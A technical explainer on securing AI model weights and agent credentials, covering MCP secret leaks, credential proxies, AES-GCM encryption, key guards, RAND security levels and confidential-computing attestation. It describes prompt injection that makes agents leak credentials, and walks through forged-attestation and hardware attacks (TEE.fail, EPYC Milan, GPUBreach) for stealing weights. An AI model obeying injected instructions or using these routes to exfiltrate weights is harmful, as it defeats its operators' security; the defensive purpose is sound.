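Agents need credentials to use other services, and developers often put them in configuration files. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The 24,008 secrets in the second row of the earlier table came from MCP configuration files, and 2,117 worked. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often show users how to paste a key into the file. GitGuardian also found more than 180 leaked secrets in the public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant. One of these secrets gave full access to a financial start-up's cluster.

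An agent can also reveal a secret while it works. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and documents it reads, and the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection. If the agent can see a credential in its instructions, files or program settings, an attacker can try to make it repeat the credential or send it elsewhere. Telling the agent to keep the credential secret is not a reliable defence, because the attacker's text may override that instruction. If the agent runs a malicious program that can read the same settings, the program can steal the credential even if the agent never repeats it, as JFrog's case showed.

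The safer arrangement keeps the credential in a separate program, called a proxy, that the agent cannot inspect:

1. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential, for example to open one customer's billing record.
2. The proxy checks that the agent may do this for the customer in the current conversation.
3. The proxy adds the credential and sends the request on.
4. The proxy returns the answer, after removing any credential that appears in it.

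An agent cannot reveal a credential it never had, but an attacker can still trick it into making harmful requests that the proxy allows, so the second step matters most. In the example service, a support agent limited to one customer at a time could expose about 0.5 TB, while an agent with general access could expose all 5 PB. GitGuardian also recommends that a person approve any agent action that affects production systems or databases. To test that the agent holds no credentials, the operator can ask it to print all its settings and files and check that they contain no working keys, passwords or tokens.

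### How the controls compare

Besides scanning for existing secrets, operators can issue short-lived credentials, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who finds it in a public repository the next day can't use it. But a thief who steals it soon after it is issued may have enough time to copy the example service's weights, which takes about 27 minutes. A 15-minute token would expire before the copy finished, although some storage services let a download continue after the token expires.

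Workload identity goes further by removing the stored credential, so nobody has to put a password in a file. When a program starts, an identity service checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which software it is running. The service issues a short-lived, signed identity document, which the program presents to the key management service. GitGuardian recommends this approach and names SPIFFE, an open standard for it, and SPIRE, a free program that implements the standard.

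The Hugging Face intrusion shows the limits of both controls. Some of the credentials involved were temporary, but the intruder was running code inside the company's systems and could request new ones. The intruder used the cluster's own system to create tokens valid for 24 hours. An identity service also has its own signing key, and a thief who copies that key can impersonate any program.

| Route | Secret scanning | Short-lived credentials | Workload identity | Keys out of the agent's reach |
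|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration files | Catches familiar formats; misses unusual keys and unscanned places | Most leaked credentials expire before anyone finds them | Nothing to paste into a file, except for outside services that still require keys | Removes keys from agents' files only |
| Training data | Removes the secrets it recognises | Credentials expire before the model's release | Fewer secrets to collect; customers still paste their own | No effect |
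| Malware | Reduces the number of secrets lying around | Malware can use a credential immediately | Malware inside a program can use that program's identity | Helps if the malware runs beside the agent |
| Insiders | Catches accidents only | Limits use after someone leaves | No password to take home; permissions remain open to misuse | No effect |
| Over-broad permissions | No effect | Shortens the misuse | Makes separate permissions easier, but someone still has to set them | The proxy can refuse requests |
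| AI agents | Finds keys in configuration files | Limits the use of a revealed token | The agent can still reveal its current token | Prevents disclosure, but not harmful requests that the proxy allows |

Workload identity is the best first step for the example service's model servers, because their credentials can unlock the weights. Scanning is still needed for people and outside services that cannot use workload identity. Agents that read text from strangers need a proxy. None of these controls can take back a data key that an intruder has already unwrapped.

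## Encrypting stored weights and guarding the key

Encrypting the example service's 2 TB weight file is fairly quick. It is harder to avoid a few mistakes that defeat the encryption and to control who can use the 32-byte key that decrypts the file.

### Splitting and encrypting the file

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) transforms 16 bytes at a time, so encrypting a long file also requires a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher to one block after another. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) sets out NIST's rules for Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a widely used mode. GCM encrypts the data and also produces an authentication tag, a checksum of up to 16 bytes that depends on the key. A server that decrypts the data recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the tags differ.

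Some older modes hide data without detecting changes to it. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, explain that a damaged ciphertext often decrypts to something other than the nonsense many users expect. In plain counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Each of the example service's 16-bit weights has a sign bit, so an intruder who can write to storage could reverse the signs of chosen weights without being able to read any of them. The current version of TLS supports only modes that also check integrity.

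The service could encrypt its weights as follows:

1. Generate a random 256-bit data key for this version of the model and no other.
2. Split the file into 2,000 parts of 1 GB each.
3. Encrypt each part with AES-GCM, using the full 16-byte tag and a new nonce, a number that the program uses only once with a given key.
4. Give GCM the model's name, its version, the part's number and the total number of parts as "additional authenticated data". The tag covers this information, but GCM leaves it readable.
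5. Send the data key to the key management service, which wraps it under a wrapping key reserved for weights.
6. Store the encrypted parts, nonces, tags and wrapped key together. Keep the wrapping key in a hardware security module, in a separate account with different administrators.
7. Decrypt a trial copy and compare its digest with the original's. Then erase the plaintext file and the readable data key.

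Encrypting 2 TB with GCM requires splitting it into at least 30 parts. GCM numbers its blocks with a 32-bit counter, which would start repeating after about 4.3 billion blocks, so Dworkin limits each encryption to 2^39 − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB).

Smaller parts are more practical. A server should not use any of a part until it has checked the tag, so with the largest parts it would have to hold 64 GiB of unverified weights. Long parts also make forgery easier. Dworkin puts the chance that one attempt at a certain kind of forgery succeeds at about n/2^t, where n is the number of blocks and t is the tag length in bits. For a 1 GB part with a 128-bit tag, that is about 2 in 10^31. For a 64 GiB part with a 32-bit tag, it is close to 1, which is why the recommendation allows such short tags only under special restrictions. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) said the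 planned revision would remove tags shorter than 96 bits. Full tags need little storage; 2,000 of them, with their 12-byte nonces, take up 56 KB.

Step 4 prevents an intruder who can write to storage from swapping two parts or deleting the last hundred, which would otherwise leave every remaining tag correct. The protection works only if the loading program supplies the name, version and numbers it expects, because a program that copies them from the file it is checking will accept whatever the intruder put there. The expected version should come from a signed release record. Otherwise, an intruder could replace the whole model with an older one and that older model's wrapped key.

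### What happens when a nonce repeats

GCM encrypts by combining each block of plaintext with a block of random-looking bits that the cipher generates from the key, the nonce and the block's number. If N is the nonce and i the block's number, then

C_i = P_i ⊕ E(K, N, i)

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the service encrypts two parts, P and P′, with the same key and nonce, the random-looking bits are identical and cancel out:

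C_i ⊕ C′_i = P_i ⊕ P′_i

Anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows one plaintext can now calculate the other without the key.

This could easily happen to the example service. Suppose a programmer uses each part's number as its nonce. The numbers are unique within one version of the model, but if the service trains the model further and encrypts the new version with the old data key, part 7 of both versions will share a key and a nonce. If the company later publishes the old model, an intruder with both encrypted files can recover all the weights of the new one. Generating a new data key for each version, as in step 1, prevents this.

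A repeated nonce also lets an attacker forge tags. GCM calculates each tag from a secret value that depends only on the key, then masks the result with bits that depend on the key and nonce. When a nonce repeats, the masks cancel too, leaving an equation in which the secret value is the only unknown. An attacker who solves it can alter the weights and calculate a correct tag for them. Dworkin calls nonce uniqueness "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

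To choose a nonce, a program can either combine a number identifying the machine with a counter that goes up at each encryption, or pick at least 12 random bytes each time. The counter method can repeat a nonce if the counter restarts after a power cut, or if an operator clones a virtual machine and both copies continue from the same value. For random nonces, Dworkin limits each key to 2^32 encryptions, about 4.3 billion, which keeps the chance of any repeat below 1 in 4 billion.

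The example service needs only 2,000 encryptions for its weights, so random nonces are the simpler choice. The limit matters more for conversations, because the service would reach it in about 430 days if it encrypted 10 million sessions a day under one key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called this a significant problem. In June 2026, NIST proposed a wider version of GCM with 24-byte nonces and asked whether 2^64 encryptions per key would be enough. It had not published a draft by then, so operators should keep to the 2007 limits.

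An auditor can look for repeated nonces without decrypting anything, because nonces are not secret. A short script can read them from the stored parts and list any that occur more than once under the same data key. The auditor should also change one byte of a test copy, swap two of its parts and delete its last part. The server should refuse to load the model after each of these changes.

### Why the key is easier to steal than the weights

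The table compares the time it takes to copy the weights with the time it takes to copy the key that decrypts them. The middle column assumes that the thief first reduces each weight from 16 bits to 4. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that such copies still perform decently.

| Limit on outgoing data | All 2 TB | 4-bit copy, 500 GB | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Less than a microsecond |
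| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 26 microseconds |
| 400 KB per hour | About 570 years | About 140 years | 0.3 seconds |

The last limit comes from an example in RAND's report of a server where approved researchers can run any code on the weights but can take out very little data. A limit like this is a strong defence against someone who has reached the readable weights but still has to get them out. It barely delays the theft of a key, which is all an attacker needs if they already have the encrypted file. A 256-bit key can be written as 64 characters, so a thief can copy it onto a slip of paper without using a network.

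RAND recommends a generous safety margin for such limits. Besides the 4-bit copies, it notes that in some model designs a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It suggests assuming that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size. For the example service, that means 200 GB, which would take less than two days to copy at 10 megabits per second.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. One of RAND's stricter benchmarks limits everything that leaves a protected group of machines each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%, or 100 GB. If each of the example service's 10 million daily sessions produces 4 KB of text, the service sends out 40 GB a day and reaches the yearly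 limit in two and a half days. It could divide the traffic among about 150 copies of the model, each with its own limit, but an intruder who controlled several copies could combine their allowances.

Strict limits therefore suit research machines better than servers that handle customer requests, but they do not protect the key on either. To protect the key, the operator has to control who can use it and detect each use.

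### Guards for the wrapping key

Operators can protect the wrapping key with one or more safeguards, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into many computers.

| Guard | How it works | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vault | Keeps keys encrypted on disk and uses them in ordinary memory | An administrator of the machine, or malware with the same rights, can copy the key | Passwords and tokens; small services |
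| TPM | Ties a key to one computer and can refuse to use it if the computer started with unexpected software | An intruder on the approved computer can still use the key; a key with no backup is lost if the chip fails | Encrypting disks; proving which server is asking |
| Hardware security module | Uses keys inside a tamper-resistant device | An intruder with a valid credential can have data keys unwrapped | Wrapping keys |
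| Approval by several people | Blocks an action until, say, two of five named employees agree | Too slow for routine server starts; tired staff approve requests without reading them | Exporting or deleting keys; changing permissions |
| Split key | Gives each holder a share that is useless alone | The full key usually exists on one machine while the holders combine their shares | Offline backups of wrapping keys |

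For the example service, a hardware security module is the best choice for everyday use. RAND's guide to the AI lifecycle also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. A buyer should ask for the device's certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and check that it covers the version being sold.

Requiring several people to approve rare actions is a useful addition. RAND's benchmarks first include this at the level meant to stop insiders. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass approval, for example by using a "force submit" button or editing files directly. A good test is to ask an administrator to try both.

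A split key is a good way to protect a backup. The simplest method creates several random strings that combine to give the key, so that every holder has to take part. A method called Shamir's secret sharing requires only some of them. To let any three of five people recover the key K, a program picks two random numbers, a and b, and a prime number p larger than any possible key. It then calculates

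f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p)

and gives the five holders f(1) to f(5). Three points determine the curve and therefore K, which is its value at x = 0. Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both.

Requiring more shares to reconstruct the key makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of having a share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it.

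| Arrangement | Thief gets the key | Owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| Any three of five shares | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% |
| All five shares | 1 in 10 billion | 23% |

Requiring three of five shares protects against both theft and loss much better than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five makes theft almost impossible, but the owner would probably lose the key within a few years. The calculation depends on the holders being independent. If three of them keep their shares in the same company password manager, a thief can get the key with one break-in.

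### When an intruder can ask for decryption

An intruder who has a model server's credential can get a hardware security module to unwrap the data key, even when the module is working as designed. Rate limiting does not prevent this, because the intruder needs only one request.

The operator can make that one request harder to send and easier to notice:

- **Limit where requests come from.** Besides reserving decryption for the model servers, the operator can accept their requests only from their own network. An auditor can copy a test server's credential to another machine and check that the same request fails there.
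- **Tie the request to a model.** Many key management services let the caller attach a label when wrapping a key and then require the same label for unwrapping. A server that runs one model then cannot unwrap the key to another.
- **Compare requests with server starts.** If 400 servers restart once a week and each needs the key once, the log should show 400 requests. One more needs an explanation.
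- **Require approval outside planned work.** Routine starts can go ahead automatically, while a request from an engineer's account waits for a second person.

The comparison with server starts reveals a theft only after the intruder has the data key. The first two measures can prevent theft, but they fail against an intruder who is running code on a genuine model server. Requiring attestation before releasing the key adds protection, although the server still has to decrypt the weights in its memory.

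RAND's more radical proposal for the most sensitive models is a device, similar to a hardware security module, that holds the weights and runs the model internally. It would return only the model's answers and be unable to output the weights, so no data key would ever leave it. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. Designers would have to work out how to copy weights between devices and how to stop someone from reconstructing them from the results of fine-tuning (further training on new data).

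None of these measures apply to people who receive the weights legitimately. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. RAND cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Stronger encryption on the companies' servers would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients needed readable weights to run the models.

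### RAND's five security levels

Operators can use RAND's benchmarks to match key storage to the attackers they expect. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Encryption and key storage | Related limits on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks, on a best-effort basis | A log of each access |
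| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | At least 256-bit encryption; all keys in a key management system; authentication before a key can decrypt | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keys and weights on dedicated machines, shared with no other organisation or less secure program | At most 20 people able to copy the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | A key that protected hardware generates and never releases | Hardware limits on all outgoing data |
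| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | Weights only on an isolated network or inside the proposed device |

The required key length is the same from level 2 upward. Higher levels differ in which machines hold the keys and how few people can access the weights.

The level 5 rule against key recovery removes a back door that an intruder could use, but it also means that if the key is lost, the weights it encrypts can never be read again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that lost the only key to its only copy of such a model would have to spend a similar amount to train it again. For most services, a split backup of the key is more sensible.

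RAND describes the benchmarks as a rough guide, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but diverged more at each higher one. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged level 5 out of reach in 2024.

The example service should aim for level 3 for key storage. Level 2 does not protect against insiders, and a service with 10,000 business customers has many employees and contractors who could misuse a credential. This means using a dedicated hardware security module and requiring two approvals for any export or change of permissions.

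RAND has since extended the scheme without changing these requirements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies five similar levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and renames the original ones "weight security levels". Encryption is less useful for know-how, which also exists in conversations and in employees' heads. But a thief who studies stolen weights may work out some of the techniques that produced them, so the paper treats an appropriate level of weight security as a precondition for protecting the techniques.

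### Requirements in the European Union and the United States

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security and the keys in a TPM. They can use other safeguards that achieve the same objective, so a company should be able to justify using a hardware security module instead. The key length matches RAND's level 2, but the Code is more specific about the hardware. An operator who follows the Code still has to restrict who can request decryption.

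The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Code may influence practice outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

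NIST's rules for GCM apply to US federal agencies, and private companies can choose to follow them. To claim compliance under the government's validation programme, a product must run GCM inside a cryptographic module that meets the FIPS 140 standard, and its maker must document how it keeps nonces unique. A company can ask its supplier for that document even if no law requires it to. The rules cover encryption in general and do not mention model weights.

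RAND fills part of this gap by borrowing from US government security standards. Its level 3 includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, which covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 4 adds controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. Level 5 calls for the protection given to top-secret material. A company that sells cloud services to the US government may therefore already have many of these controls, but it still has to apply them to its weights and their keys.

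## Releasing weight keys only to verified hardware

Encrypting stored weights protects them only until a server decrypts them to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. Even if a hardware security module guards the wrapping key, the decrypted weights end up in the server's memory, where an administrator of the machine could copy them.

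Confidential computing runs a program in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware also signs an attestation of the machine and its software. The key management service can withhold the data key from any machine whose attestation does not match an approved list, so a stolen token alone is no longer enough to get the key. The weak point is the hardware's signing keys, which researchers have extracted from Intel and AMD processors.

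### How a server obtains the key

Security engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. On current servers it is often a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory under a temporary key, so the host's operating system can read only ciphertext.

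In the example service, a model server would get the key to the weights as follows:

1. The server starts a virtual machine in confidential mode, and the processor computes digests, known as measurements, of the software it loads.
2. A program inside the virtual machine generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The program collects a signed report from each graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's calculations.
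4. The main processor (CPU) signs an attestation that covers the measurements, the new public key and the GPU reports.
5. The program sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key management service.
6. The service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with its approved list.
7. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
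8. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

The exchange with the key service follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design. Nesting the GPU's report inside the CPU's attestation prevents anyone from later swapping in a report from a different GPU. This technique comes from *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026). An eavesdropper who copies the attestation cannot decrypt the reply, because only the virtual machine has the private key.

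The GPU's report needs its own checks, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU, and the GPU combines it with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) to derive the key that signs its reports. A verification program checks a chain of five certificates linking the GPU to Nvidia, using its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values downloaded from Nvidia. Operators should therefore decide in advance what happens if Nvidia's servers are unreachable, since a strict verifier would prevent model servers from starting.

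### Where the weights are encrypted

Confidential mode does not keep the weights encrypted everywhere. The table follows them from storage to the GPU on Nvidia's recent server hardware.

| Location | State of the weights | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted under the data key | Anyone with the file and the data key |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Programs inside the virtual machine |
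| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted under temporary session keys | The virtual machine and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind hardware access controls | Programs with access to the GPU from inside the virtual machine; possibly someone who physically probes the memory |
| Links between GPUs in one machine | Encrypted on Nvidia's Blackwell B200 | The connected GPUs |

Published papers disagree about whether the weights also stay encrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says they do. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says Nvidia's hardware controls access to this memory but leaves the contents in plaintext.

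Jain and colleagues' description is better supported. Gu and colleagues also found that code and data have to be in plaintext in the H100's memory, behind a firewall that blocks the host. Asad and Grunseid measured speed, not security, and their list of what the hardware encrypts includes data transfers, commands and traffic between GPUs, but not the memory itself. Jain and colleagues plausibly explain that the memory is left unencrypted because a GPU reads the weights every time it runs the model, and decrypting them on each read would be too slow.

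The firewall blocks most access from the host. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers, which hold its settings. Turning on confidential mode reduced the share that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%. The 1,042 locations that were still readable have no public documentation. They also found that some information about commands travels between the CPU and GPU unencrypted. They could not establish whether data sent through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, was fully protected, because parts of CUDA are closed-source.

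In the example service, confidential mode should therefore stop a cloud administrator from reading the weights with software, but a laboratory that can open the GPU's package might still recover them. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

CloakLM partially protects the plaintext in GPU memory. It shuffles the model's layers and scatters their pages across the memory, so a raw copy doesn't hold the weights in a usable order. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". An intruder who controls the operating system can read the map the software uses to find the weights and undo the shuffling. CloakLM is therefore most useful on accelerators without a confidential mode.

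### The effect on speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one machine with confidential mode on and off. The machine had eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, fully tuned | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
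| Poorly suited software, settings or workloads | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown came from commands sent from the CPU to a GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower, while bundling them into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. The slowdown from encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to remove, which is why training slows down more.

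Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 10–20% overhead for confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid measured lower figures on newer hardware in a controlled comparison, and they report that Nvidia reached a similar result. If the example service runs 400 servers, a 3% slowdown would require buying about 12 more, while a 30–40% slowdown would require 170 to 270 more. An operator should fix the software before buying more hardware.

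The example model is also too large for the machine in the benchmark. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so 2 TB of weights need at least 11 GPUs, which means using two of these machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode. They also did not measure how long attestation takes. Each GPU can receive about 10 GB of encrypted data per second, so sixteen GPUs loading 125 GB each would finish in about 13 seconds if storage could supply the data fast enough.

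### Who can change the release rules

Attestation protects the key only if the key management service enforces it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run that service.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up; may already support attestation | An intruder with an administrator account, or the provider itself, can bypass the rules |
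| A machine that the model's owner controls | A stolen cloud account cannot change the rules | The owner has to build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect the connection |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

With the first option, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can edit the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, then download the encrypted weights and unwrap the weights' key, all without forging anything.

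The example service aims for RAND's third security level, so it could use the cloud provider's key service in a separate account and require two people to approve each policy change. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest levels effectively require the key service to run inside the enclave.

For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an intruder less time to send the service a request. But a server that crashes at night cannot reload the model until a person or an automatic procedure reconnects the service.

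### Maintaining the approved list

A matching measurement proves that a server is running the approved software, but not that the software is safe. An intruder who alters the software before it is approved can get malicious code onto the approved list, and that code could send out the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties independently build the software from the same source code and check that the results are identical. They also recommend leaving out unnecessary packages, because each one could contain a flaw.

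The operator also has to remove old versions from the approved list, because an intruder could start a flawed one on genuine hardware, pass attestation and use the flaw to take the key. The service should reject enclaves in debug mode, since a debugger can read their memory.

An auditor can test the rules with a dummy key and a server that has a valid credential. The key service should refuse each of these requests:

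- a request from the approved program after the auditor has changed one byte of it
- a request from the approved program in debug mode
- a request from a version that the operator has withdrawn
- a request with no attestation at all

The auditor should then ask one administrator to try to add a new measurement to the list without a second person's approval. The attempt should also fail.

### Models on customers' devices

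A company that installs its model on phones, cars or medical devices has a harder problem, because the attacker may own the machine. On many of these devices, the CPU and the AI accelerator share memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) showed the risk on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer, by recovering every byte of the weights of three small models. The attack required ordinary administrator rights but no software flaw.

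Naskar's proposed design, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypts them inside the chip:

1. The device's manufacturer gives each chip its own key pair and fuses the private key into the chip, where no ordinary software can read it.
2. The developer encrypts the model with a random 256-bit key. It then encrypts this key with the chip's public key, together with a digest that identifies the approved app.
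3. A secure processor in the chip recovers the model's key and checks that the approved app is making the request.
4. The secure processor passes the key to a decryption engine that sits between the shared memory and the accelerator.
5. The engine decrypts 64 bytes at a time and puts them in the accelerator's internal memory, which the CPU cannot read.

The engine does most of its work while waiting for data to arrive. On three test platforms, generating the bits needed to decrypt 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while a memory read took 39 to 72. Naskar therefore projects that Tessera could reach 98.4% of the maximum memory speed. Nobody has built the chip yet, so Naskar calculated this figure from measurements on other hardware.

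Tessera uses counter mode and bases each counter on the data's address in memory. Reusing a counter would leak information about the weights, for the same reason that reusing a nonce does in GCM. The scheme supports models of up to 256 GiB, which is about a seventh of the example model's size but enough for most devices. The decryption step does not check an authentication tag, so without some other safeguard the owner could alter the weights without being able to read them.

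Naskar assumes that the attacker does not open the chip, disturb it with electrical faults or tamper with it in the factory, and he defers attacks that measure its physical behaviour to later work. These assumptions are optimistic for a device that its owner can keep in a laboratory for months. Every device carries the same weights, so the attacker needs to break into only one, even if each has a different key. The example service should keep its main model on its own servers and install only smaller models whose theft it could tolerate.

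### How a forged attestation obtains the weight key

A key service trusts an attestation because of its signature. If an intruder copies the key that makes the signature, the service can no longer distinguish a protected server from an ordinary computer. Suppose the intruder already has the example service's encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and a model server's token:

1. The intruder obtains an attestation signing key from a genuine processor, possibly one they bought.
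2. They create a new key pair on an ordinary computer with no protected memory.
3. They write an attestation that lists the approved software, up-to-date firmware and their own public key, and sign it with the stolen signing key. The approved measurements are usually easy to find, because the enclave's program is normally not secret.
4. The key service finds a valid signature and matching measurements. It unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the intruder's public key.
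5. The intruder recovers the data key and decrypts all 2 TB.

The key service would log a normal release. Researchers have already obtained a secret this way, though not the key to an AI model. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, a September 2025 attack on older Intel servers. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the secret seed that its members share. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

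### TEE.fail and its effect on Nvidia attestation

In October 2025, some of the same researchers extended the method to servers with newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false TDX attestations. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while an earlier study had estimated that equipment for this kind of attack would cost about $170,000.

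The attacker needs physical access to place equipment between a memory module and the motherboard, as well as control of the host's operating system. With both, the attack takes three minutes, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

TEE.fail works because the processor produces the same encrypted output whenever it writes the same data to the same address, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. Earlier Intel chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up some of that protection to support up to 1 TB on servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix this on existing processors with an update.

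Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting the company's signing keys. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's GPU reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can therefore present a genuine report from one GPU as evidence about another computer. The researchers did this with a chat program for language models, which passed Nvidia's checks while running without any protection.

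If the CPU's signing key has leaked, nesting the GPU's report inside the CPU's attestation does not stop an attacker from using a borrowed GPU report. The attacker can put the borrowed report into a forged CPU attestation and sign both together. One stolen Intel key can therefore defeat a key service that checks both manufacturers' signatures.

On a recent AMD EPYC server chip, the researchers instead recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. An intruder might be able to take other secrets directly from protected memory the same way, without forging an attestation.

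### The EPYC Milan attack

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret root seed from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) derive their attestation keys. Their attack uses only software and needs no physical access.

AMD designed these keys so that old firmware could not pass itself off as new. The processor starts with a root seed, s₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a hash function H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. For a layer of firmware with version number v, the seed is

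s_v = H^(255 − v)(s₂₅₅)

where the exponent is the number of times the processor applies H. An intruder who breaks version 3 gets s₃ and can calculate the seeds for versions 2 and 1, but not for version 4. Someone with s₂₅₅ can calculate them all. Shen and Qin could therefore forge valid attestations for any firmware version, including versions that AMD had not yet released.

The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which is often possible through the server's remote management system. A dishonest employee of the cloud provider could have this access, as could an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems. Shen and Qin tested the attack on the EPYC 7413 and did not show that it works on later generations. They have published their code, so operators should assume others can repeat it.

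The attack combines a flaw in startup code that AMD cannot change after manufacture with a lack of protection against changes to the fuses that store the root seed. The flaw lets an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. A processor attacked last year may look normal today, but its root seed remains compromised. The example service should not accept attestations from Milan processors when releasing its weight keys, even if their firmware is current.

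### GPUBreach

An attacker may also be able to read the plaintext in GPU memory without an attestation key. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses some memory cells until bits flip in their neighbours. An ordinary program could flip bits in the tables that control memory access and then read other programs' data on the same GPU.

The researchers recovered a complete private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that used Nvidia's encryption library. Most attempts failed because the key was in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time. Weights are easier to copy because they stay in memory for as long as the model is running. The researchers copied the weights of models with about 7 billion parameters in roughly a minute and a half. They also used the GPU to take over the host computer.

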